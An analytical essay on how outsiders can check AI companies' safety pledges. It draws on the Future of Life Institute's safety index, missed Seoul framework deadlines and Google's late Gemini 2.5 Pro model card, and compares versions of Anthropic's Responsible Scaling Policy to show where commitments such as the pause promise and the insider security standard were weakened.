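The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is much broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies. It used 37 indicators in six areas, which range from the companies' tests to their treatment of whistleblowers. Its staff drew on company documents and press investigations, and sent every company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades.

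| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The report gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in one place and C in its table of grades. The C looks right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale.

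The reviewers who gave these grades asked a different question from Wang and colleagues. They compared each company with a standard of good practice, and only some of their indicators concerned promises the company had made. A developer that had promised nothing could still fail. The safety framework grade is more relevant to pledges, but it mostly measures the quality of the document. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but avoided an F partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

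*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* assesses only the text of the frameworks. It scores twelve of them against 65 criteria and explains each of the 780 scores. This helps identify weak promises, but a company could score well by promising a great deal and doing none of it.

The index's evidence on conduct is more useful here than its letter grades. Its reviewers noted that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. They also noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Neither finding shows a breach by itself. An outsider would have to compare each one with a particular pledge, and many testing pledges apply to public release but don't cover internal use.

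The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, because the reviewers thought its current text was the most detailed of the nine companies' efforts. Since a company can get the top grade after weakening an important pledge, readers looking for such changes need to read the comments under the grades.

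### The objection that the graders are campaigners

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of the panel share its worries. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, gave dire warnings at a United Nations conference the same week. The institute openly describes the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure" on companies.

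Two of the 37 indicators strengthen this objection. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The other is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A developer could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks on both. Reviewers were free to ignore these indicators, but they measure agreement and cooperation with the institute more than they measure safety. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's overall grade.

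Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide how to use the models and can add whatever controls they need. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety framework after promising to publish one. Meta published one while it was releasing open-weight models.

It makes sense to judge the evidence separately from the grades. The institute published the material its reviewers used, with links, so even hostile readers can check whether a company has a framework or a whistleblowing policy, whatever they think about superintelligence. But the difference between a C and a D+ depends on what seven reviewers think a good company should do. The institute also admits that it had to assume official reports were truthful.

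A scorecard covers many companies in little depth. An outsider can usually learn more about a single promise that includes a date or a number by following it from beginning to end.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories were to publish their frameworks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and Naver published one later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft did not publish theirs until the month of the summit. Nine of the original sixteen signatories can therefore fairly claim to have met the deadline.

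xAI met it only in part. In February it published a document marked as a draft, which was to apply to future models that the company was not yet developing, and it promised a revised version within three months. May came and went without one. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the missed date and the press picked it up. xAI published a finished framework in August 2025, about six months after the summit. Whether the draft was enough is debatable, since the Seoul text required companies to publish a framework and did not say that it had to be final. But a framework that covers none of a company's existing models can't have been what the governments wanted. The three-month promise was simpler, and xAI broke it.

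The other six original signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, and none of these six was among them. METR also left IBM and Samsung off its separate list of companies without frameworks, either because they published later or because METR counted their documents differently. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

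No insider had to take a risk to reveal any of this. But someone had to keep track of the promises, because companies don't announce that they have missed a deadline, and the governments that secured the promises set no penalty for breaking them.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (its name for a system card), though it called the model its most intelligent. Google had signed the White House commitments, promising a report on each significant public release. By Wang and colleagues' count, it was keeping that promise fairly well three months before the launch, scoring 86% for public reporting.

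TechCrunch asked Google about the missing model card in early April. Google replied that the release was "experimental", a limited way of getting feedback before the full launch. It said it had already tested the model for safety, including by red-teaming, and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. At the time of this reply, people could already use the model for free in Google's Gemini app.

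Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 in mid-April, about three weeks after the model's release. Critics complained that the card left out the results of the dangerous-capability tests described in Google's own safety framework. Google published a fuller version at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks.

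Google and its critics disagree about what counts as a release. Google declared the model generally available in June 2025, which would make the model card two months early, while critics count from the earlier launch, which makes it three weeks late. The critics have the better case, because the pledge covered public releases and a free app is public in any ordinary sense. People who used the model in those three weeks could not know what the tests had found. But the White House text did not require the report to come out on the same day as the model, so the delay defeated the purpose of the pledge without clearly breaking its terms.

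The case also shows that a yearly check can miss a report that is published late. Someone who looked at Google's site in December 2024 would have found reports on its models, and someone who looked in May 2025 would have found a full report on this one. Only someone who recorded the dates of the launch and of each document would have noticed the delay.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised computing power to its team for controlling far more capable AI systems, but it published nothing that would have let outsiders track whether the team received it. The first public sign of trouble came in May 2024, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, and Fortune's sources then said the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests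 for computing power.

Their account is persuasive. It came from several people, it fits what Leike had written under his own name, and the team had dissolved less than a year into the four-year promise. Yet it doesn't quite prove a breach. OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and it moved some of the staff to other groups that could have received the rest of that power later.

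In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as the pledge it had made the year before. But the original pledge was for work on controlling systems much more capable than people, whereas "safety efforts" could include filters that stop a chatbot from being abusive. OpenAI might therefore reach 20% under the new wording while giving very little to the work it first promised to support.

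An outsider who relied on published documents would have learned almost nothing about this. The announcement stayed on OpenAI's website, the company continued to publish safety research, and no deadline passed, since the four years end in July 2027. The public can now say with some confidence that the team did not get what it had been promised, but still does not know how much computing power OpenAI has spent on the problem since.

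## Finding changes in the text of a pledge

A company that no longer wants to keep a pledge can rewrite it so that its conduct matches its promises again. Rewriting is common. Anthropic, for example, published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the edits were harmless, and some made the policy stricter. To find the edits that weakened it, an outsider has to compare the versions, and then compare the differences with what the company told the public.

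### How to compare two versions

Before anything changes, an outsider should save the policy, the web page that describes it, the changelog and any announcement, and record the date. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that keeps dated copies of web pages, is a good place to store them, because a company could accuse a critic of altering a private copy. The outsider should also record each file's hash, a short code that changes if even one character in the file does. A version number isn't enough to show whether a file has changed. Copies of Anthropic's policy from 2 April and 13 April 2025 are both labelled "Version 2.1" and have the same changelog, but the later file is slightly shorter.

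Free software can mark every word that differs between two texts, but somebody has to clean up the results. A paragraph that has moved looks like one deletion and one addition, and page numbers, line breaks and renumbered footnotes all show up as changes. Anthropic's footnote about employees who might steal a model was number 12 in October 2024 and number 11 the following March, though its wording hadn't changed.

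A redline published by the company saves much of this trouble. Anthropic's page of versions lists redlines for five of the policy's eight revisions. The three without one include the two biggest rewrites, of October 2024 and February 2026. The omission may be innocent, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, but a dropped promise is hardest to spot in those revisions.

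It is best to start with the old version and check what happened to each duty in the new one. A reader who starts with the new text will notice additions but can easily miss deleted duties, because they no longer appear. Checking each old duty takes longer but catches the deletions. It also helps to compare the newest version with the oldest, since several small edits can add up to a large one.

The next step is to check the differences against the company's account of them. Anthropic describes its revisions in a changelog at the end of the policy and on a page of updates on its website, and the two don't always agree. For version 3.1, in April 2026, the web page listed two minor updates and described neither as significantly changing the substance. The changelog listed three, including a change in how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and there Anthropic acknowledged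 that the new definition of one threshold involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic can also be frank on the web page, where it stated in July 2026 that the minimum of 200 readers for an unredacted Risk Report replaced a duty to share it with all regular-clearance staff.

For each duty that changed, an outsider should also ask whether the company had recently missed it or would soon have had to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it was doubling the interval between its full evaluations to six months and that it had finished the latest round three days late under the old rule. It argued that the delay had produced better tests. A less open company might make the same change without mentioning the missed deadline.

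### Where weakening tends to sit

Some parts of a policy deserve a closer look than others.

- Footnotes can hold large exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic wrote in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk. In October 2024 a new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections. The changelog for that version, which covers "the most notable changes", doesn't mention the footnote.
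- A new definition can loosen every rule that uses the term. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research. AI tools could now be speeding up progress dramatically without a model crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress was steady or slowing. The changelog explained this one.
- Verbs and conditions can turn a duty into an option. "Will" may become "aim to", or a new "if" may appear. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the 2025 version provides for outside review only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The critic called this weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.
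- A company can move a duty to another document. Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has kept many detailed goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Someone who compares only the policy could miss a change to the roadmap.
- The rules for changing the policy can themselves change. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect. The current policy allows publication "prior to or on" that date. No changelog entry mentions the difference, which is small, though it removes the only guarantee of advance warning. A fixed notice period would give outsiders more protection than either wording.
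- Whole pages can disappear. Comparing versions won't reveal this, because there is no new version to compare.

An edit in one of these places doesn't necessarily weaken the pledge. The October 2024 revision that added the footnote about rivals also added channels for staff to report noncompliance.

### The promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A higher level meant a more dangerous model and stricter safeguards. In September 2023 the company placed its existing models at ASL-2 and defined ASL-3. It left ASL-4 for later, but committed to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" and to do the same for each level after that. According to a table in the policy, Anthropic had to define both the dangerous capabilities and the "warning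 sign evaluations", tests for signs that a model was getting close to those capabilities, by then.

This precaution was sensible because a company that writes its tests after training a model already has some idea of how the model will do, and may be tempted to write tests the model can pass. Anthropic said it aimed to always have rules in place for its next model, without having to guess at the rules for every later one.

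Anthropic weakened the promise in two stages. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised to add the ASL-4 capability thresholds to the policy, and to test any model that reached the ASL-3 thresholds against the ASL-4 ones before deploying it. It no longer promised to define evaluations, and the deadline moved from training to deployment. Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, ended the commitment. Anthropic instead said it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, and add any for which those safeguards were too weak. In the same version, it set two thresholds that it expected to require ASL-4 protections of some kind, one for help for state weapons programmes and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. It left most of the detail of those protections for later.

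Anthropic disclosed the change in the last paragraph of version 2.1, which is part of the changelog. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and defining them level by level would add needless complexity. The copy from 2 April 2025 already contains this paragraph, so Anthropic didn't add it in response to later criticism.

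The web page gives much less detail. It describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and lists the new commitment to re-evaluate thresholds but not the one it replaced, so a reader would think that Anthropic had only added a commitment.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3 safeguards. The same day the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reported on the missing promise in his newsletter, Obsolete. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic had released a model it treated as ASL-3 without meeting the requirements it had once set for doing so.

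A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, citing the requirement for board approval. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this, but replied that the original promise had also covered the warning sign evaluations, which the policy still lacked.

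Obsolete also corrected itself, clarifying that the version history didn't explicitly mention the dropped promise but a redline linked from the same page did discuss it. It isn't clear which redline Obsolete meant. By November 2026, the page listed one for version 2.2 but none for version 2.1. Obsolete may have meant the 2.2 redline, which was out by the time of the correction. Version 2.2 reprints the older changelog entries, so the paragraph discussing the promise would have appeared there as existing text, not as a marked change. Or Anthropic may have published a redline for 2.1 and later taken it down.

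Anthropic stated the change in the policy, gave a reason, and left the statement in every later version. At least one reader on a specialist forum quoted the paragraph and worried that it was the start of a slippery slope. But the web page, which far more people are likely to read, left out this change, the one part of the update that took something away. "Quietly" is therefore a fair description of the web page but not of the policy.

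It wasn't a breach either, because Anthropic had removed the promise more than seven weeks before Opus 4 came out. Anthropic had also kept part of the original promise by setting some ASL-4 thresholds before the launch.

The October 2024 stage got less attention, though it was arguably the less openly disclosed of the two. The changelog for version 2.0, the revision the spokesperson pointed to, has entries on the new meaning of "ASL" and on the end of tests chosen in advance. A careful reader could have worked out from these that the old promise no longer fitted the policy, but no entry mentions the promise itself.

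A word-by-word comparison also reveals a change that the article missed. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected that a model able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher would need security strong enough to stop theft by states. Version 2.1 required only ASL-3 security for such a model and reserved the stronger security for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The changelog describes this as separating one threshold into two and providing "additional detail". The edit also made one duty firmer. Anthropic had said it expected to require a written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it now promised to produce one.

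### Insiders and the security standard

Eight days before the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic changed the list of people that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard is meant to keep most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, from stealing a model's weights. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, and a footnote to the word "employees" limits that category.

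Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised in the footnote to have controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded anyone who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

The new footnote counts insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The people best placed to steal a model therefore fell outside the standard, although the main text still lists employees among the attackers it covers. The definitions also overlap. An employee who could request access but hasn't yet seems to count as both a basic and a sophisticated risk.

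Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological and chemical danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and the company thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any subject, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also thought too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. In automated research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing them.

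The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements, though he appreciated the safeguards themselves (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. The company has not shown that it would have passed, either.

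The stated reason also has a weakness. A single employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give many people an unguarded model, which is the danger Anthropic describes. The small number of possible thieves is reassuring only if none of them would do this. Outsiders can't tell how small the number is, because Anthropic didn't explain which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could ask to use them.

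Anthropic still announced the change. It recorded the revision and its reasons in the changelog, posted a redline, and described the revision accurately on the web page. It called the revision "minor", which is debatable, but readers had the information they needed to disagree. The main complaint must be that outsiders had little time to object before the standard came into use.

The footnote later became central to another dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the company had promised to withstand corporate spies, including those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. An Anthropic employee answered that the May 2025 update had excluded this threat. Critics replied that "insiders" could only mean Anthropic's own staff and contractors, not employees of the companies that run its data centres. The footnote defines how much access makes an insider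 sophisticated, but not whose employees count as insiders.

### Five shorter cases

Disclosure is best judged separately for each duty. A change is announced if the company named it everywhere it described the revision. It is partly disclosed if the company named it in one place but not another, or hinted at it without making clear what had been removed. It is unannounced if none of the company's own descriptions of the revision mentioned it.

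Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare". The rewritten page still banned using them to harm people or develop weapons, but it no longer included the broader ban. OpenAI said on the page that the new text was clearer and more readable. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI then explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By December it had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. OpenAI's explanation was reasonable, but the change counts as unannounced because OpenAI explained it only after a journalist had found the edit.

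Google adopted its weapons pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. The pledge listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with broader promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, announced the new principles in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Google referred reporters to the post, and added a note to its 2018 announcement directing readers to the new principles. Google partly disclosed the change, since the executives explained why it might want to do more military work but didn't mention that it had dropped the list.

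Shortly afterwards, Anthropic removed the White House commitments of 2023, without announcement, from its transparency hub, the part of its website that describes its safety practices. The Midas Project noticed, and TechCrunch reported it in early March 2025. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Deleting the text did not withdraw the commitments, but it made it harder for people to find out what Anthropic had promised.

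The next change was part of an announced revision. In its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". This meant giving a copy of the model extra training in a dangerous task, to see how much a determined attacker could get out of it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reported in April 2025 that the new framework required such tests only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. He pointed out that OpenAI's published list of changes left this one out. He thought it better for a company to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but wanted OpenAI to be open about having backed off. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also says that OpenAI had ignored the old promise to run these tests. OpenAI seems not to have answered the point publicly. If the critics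 are right, the revision removed the wording that would have shown OpenAI was breaking its pledge.

The removal of "safely" from the mission in OpenAI's tax returns is weaker evidence of a weakened pledge than it sounds. For several years the returns described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", without the need to make a financial return. The return for 2024, filed in November 2025, gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI did not announce the edit, and Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, pointed out the omission in February 2026. But the new wording closely follows the mission statement in the company's 2018 charter, which also commits it to building "safe and beneficial" AI. The edit also removed no duty that an outsider could have tested, because "safely" was too vague for anyone to prove a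 breach. It may still indicate what the company wants to emphasise.

| Change | Date | Class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes its ban on military use | January 2024 | Unannounced |
| Google drops its weapons pledge | February 2025 | Partly disclosed |
| White House commitments vanish from Anthropic's site | By early March 2025 | Unannounced, though the pledge stood |
| Anthropic drops the promise to define the next safety level | March 2025 | Partly disclosed |
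| OpenAI narrows its duty to test fine-tuned models | April 2025 | Unannounced |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | May 2025 | Announced |
| "Safely" leaves the mission in OpenAI's tax return | November 2025 | Unannounced |

These cases can't show how often companies disclose their retreats, because the table includes only those that somebody noticed. The insider change was the best disclosed of the seven, and it probably mattered more than the loss of "safely".

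### Trackers and their false alarms

Several public trackers save readers some of the work of comparing company policies. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 to score AI companies on safety, and he also collected and criticised their commitments. Much of that work dates from 2024 and 2025, so some entries may be out of date. The Midas Project, which caught the missing White House page, records changes to AI companies' policies on its Watchtower page. The group was still holding companies to their safety promises in early 2026.

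ConductAtlas is more automated, and was running in August 2026. It saves copies of company pages, publishes a time and a hash for each copy, and marks the differences sentence by sentence. This is close to what an outsider would do by hand, but somebody still has to read the results.

On 19 August 2026 ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had reorganised its main safety page around three steps: Teach, Test and Share. It counted three added sentences and four modified ones. But the version it had saved in June already had the same steps in the same order. The added sentences were three copies of "Your browser does not support the video tag", a message for browsers that can't play a video. OpenAI had apparently added videos to the page.

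The only real change was to a list of featured articles, where newer posts had replaced older ones. One of the posts dropped from the list was the April 2025 announcement of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A hurried reader might have thought OpenAI had withdrawn the framework, when it had only stopped featuring the post. ConductAtlas sensibly rated the update "low severity".

False alarms like this one are unavoidable, and they can far outnumber the changes that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tracker watches 100 pages and each changes once a month. It will send 1,200 alerts a year. If six of those changes weaken a pledge, a subscriber has to read 200 alerts for every one that matters, and will probably stop reading well before then.

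Trackers miss changes on pages they don't monitor, so if a company moves a duty to a new document, the move may look like a deletion, and later edits to that document may go unnoticed. The number of sentences changed is also a poor guide to a change's importance. By that measure, OpenAI's videos were a bigger change than a footnote in which Anthropic replaced "most insider risk" with "basic insider risk".

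## Judging whether a revision weakens a pledge

Companies usually present revisions to their safety pledges as improvements, and critics often call them retreats. Sometimes both are right, because a new version can describe a company's intentions more truthfully than the old one while requiring less of the company.

### A before-and-after method

It helps to compare the old and new wording under five headings: scope, trigger, required action, exceptions and decision-maker. Scope means the models, dangers and activities the pledge covers. The other four headings mean the same as they do for a single pledge.

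The next step is to look for a situation in which the two versions would require the company to act differently. If there is none, only the wording has changed. Otherwise, it matters how likely the situation is and when it would arise. Dropping a duty a few months before it would have applied may harm the public far more than dropping one that would never have applied.

A revision can widen a pledge's scope and still weaken it. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that gives novices serious help with making nerve agents. It later extends the pledge to all chemical weapons and to experts as well as novices, but adds an exception to the whole pledge for cases where its chief scientist judges that the benefits outweigh the danger. The company could truthfully say that the pledge now covers more. But the chief scientist can now approve the release of a model that helps novices make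 nerve agents, which the old pledge forbade. The revision weakened the pledge because the company made it mainly for cases like this.

Finally, an outsider should judge separately whether the new version is safer, more honest and easier to check. Judging safety means comparing both what each version requires and what the company would probably have done under each, because a strict rule protects people less than it appears to if the company would abandon it under pressure. A version is more honest if it better matches what the company intends to do and can do. It is easier to check if outsiders would be more likely to notice a breach.

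### Fixed numbers give way to judgement

Anthropic's 2023 policy set numerical rules for testing models before they became dangerous. The company measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It promised to test a model each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months regardless. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer between the level that triggered a warning and the level it considered dangerous.

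Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 arbitrary units of effective compute, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units doesn't trigger the warning and can grow to 396 before the next test. It will then be well past the warning level but still about a third below the danger level.

The 1% figure dealt with hidden abilities. A model counted as dangerous if someone could bring out the feared ability with extra work that cost less than 1% of the model's training cost. For a model that cost $200 million to train (again an invented figure), testers would have to consider what further training, clever prompting and added tools could achieve for less than $2 million.

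In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic replaced the 1% and the buffer with more general duties. Testers had to match the effort they expected from real attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. The company kept the fourfold rule but doubled the three-month interval to six months. Besides complaining about rushed testing and immature science, it argued that new research could make any specific method out of date.

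The revision also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is stricter on paper than the old rule, which let training continue unless a test gave a warning. But the company relaxed its rule on models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Previously, a model that succeeded at half of a set list of such tasks would have needed ASL-3 protections, the stricter of the two levels defined at the time. After the revision, similar abilities required only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that they did not justify ASL-3.

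It is hard to say whether the new testing rules made anyone safer. A thief with a stolen model has no reason to stop at 1%, so matching real attackers is a better aim. But the buffer gave some protection even when testers were overconfident, which an informal estimate by the same testers does not. The revision was more honest because Anthropic stopped claiming precision it lacked.

The revision also made the policy harder to check. Under the old rules, an auditor or an employee with the records could have shown that the company had exceeded a numerical limit. An employee who now thinks that the testers tried less hard than an attacker would can report only a difference of opinion. The old three-month rule had led Anthropic to admit that it finished a round of tests three days late, but the requirement that a model be "sufficiently far" from a threshold gives no number that would reveal a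 similar lapse.

### Did Anthropic promise to pause?

Part of the argument over Version 3.0, from February 2026, is about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause, so the old wording matters.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It described how a pause would work. If a test triggered a warning and the protections weren't ready, staff would stop training and check whether the test had been too conservative. If the model really was close to the next level of danger, training would not resume until the company had defined that level and had the security for it in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage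 its finances so that it could afford a pause.

That was plainly a promise. The opening summary of the 2024 version was less detailed, but Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Keeping that commitment would mean pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. GovAI reads this language as implying a pause, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, also describes the old commitments as implied. "Implied" describes the 2024 summary fairly well, but it is too weak for the 2023 text.

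People often call the promise unconditional, which isn't quite right either. It always had an exception, and the exception grew.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling made global catastrophe imminent | A rival had passed, or would soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Whenever it judged the risk justified, unless one of two duties to delay applied |
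| What it had to do in return | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government | Explain itself in a Risk Report, with approval from the board and the trust if rivals' risks played a major role |

An ordinary commercial race would not have met the 2023 exception but could easily have met the 2024 one, which required only one capable rival with weaker protections. GovAI concluded that the 2024 clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The pause commitment therefore lost much of its force in October 2024, through the footnote that Anthropic left out of its changelog, well before the company openly dropped the commitment.

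### What took its place

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Some of its duties still applied whatever its rivals did. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and to publish Risk Reports that describe how it monitors models that could sabotage its work. For models capable of automating research, it promised detailed logs of its own AI development, ambitious security research, and internal attacks on its safeguards that would find more weaknesses than its paid outside testers do.

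The stronger safeguards Anthropic had promised became recommendations, including security roughly good enough to keep state-backed thieves from taking a model's weights. According to GovAI, Anthropic lowered none of the protections it already had, so it weakened only its promises about the future. Anthropic also changed the scope, adding sabotage by AI systems as a category and removing radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why.

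Anthropic also kept two duties to delay, but both depend on its competitors. It must delay if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models, and one rival is reckless. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic left this case out on purpose, though it is close to the situation the company gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic can still choose to pause in a close race with a careless competitor, but an outsider should not expect the policy to make it do so. Even in the cases the duties cover, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information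 to know whether they apply.

A third promise is that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own, if it can do so at similar cost. It need not delay anything in the meantime. GovAI welcomed this promise because it could encourage companies to improve on each other's protections.

### The case for dropping the pause commitment

Anthropic mainly argued that a careful company that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. In 2023 it had refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse.

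Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, argued that getting one company to pause alone had never been a core aim of these policies. METR's original proposal, which he helped develop, had allowed a developer to continue if others were racing ahead, as long as it openly admitted its work was no longer safe. He also doubted that a lone pause would alert the world, because a company that stopped while its test results were still ambiguous might seem to be raising a false alarm.

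Anthropic's leaders also thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build security against state-backed thieves in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic pointed out that RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest standard of security as "currently not possible". If they were right, keeping the old promise would have meant a pause long enough for Anthropic to lose its place among the leading developers.

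The other main argument was that the old rule created a perverse incentive. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to stop, the company has a strong reason not to admit it. Ambiguous tests make it easier to avoid the admission, because staff can defend either answer. A company that only has to write a report has less to lose by being candid.

This is a good argument against letting a company decide when its own penalty applies, but Anthropic could have kept the penalty and given the decision about thresholds to someone whom a pause would not harm. It chose to leave the final judgement with its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

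### Was it a broken promise?

GovAI began with a rather negative view of the revision and ended with a more positive one. It considered three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the third option.

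The objection to using the exception also applies in part to what Anthropic did. Under the current policy, the company can still justify going ahead by pointing to the danger that rivals already pose, so it still has a reason to play down its own contribution to the danger. It needs approval from the board and the trust, which reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it.

GovAI still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a real pause would have been a convincing sign that the company took the danger seriously. Acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report and then defending the deployment is unlikely to have the same effect. GovAI worried less about this than some others, partly because it had never expected Anthropic to pause.

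It also suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above some level of ability. GovAI argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

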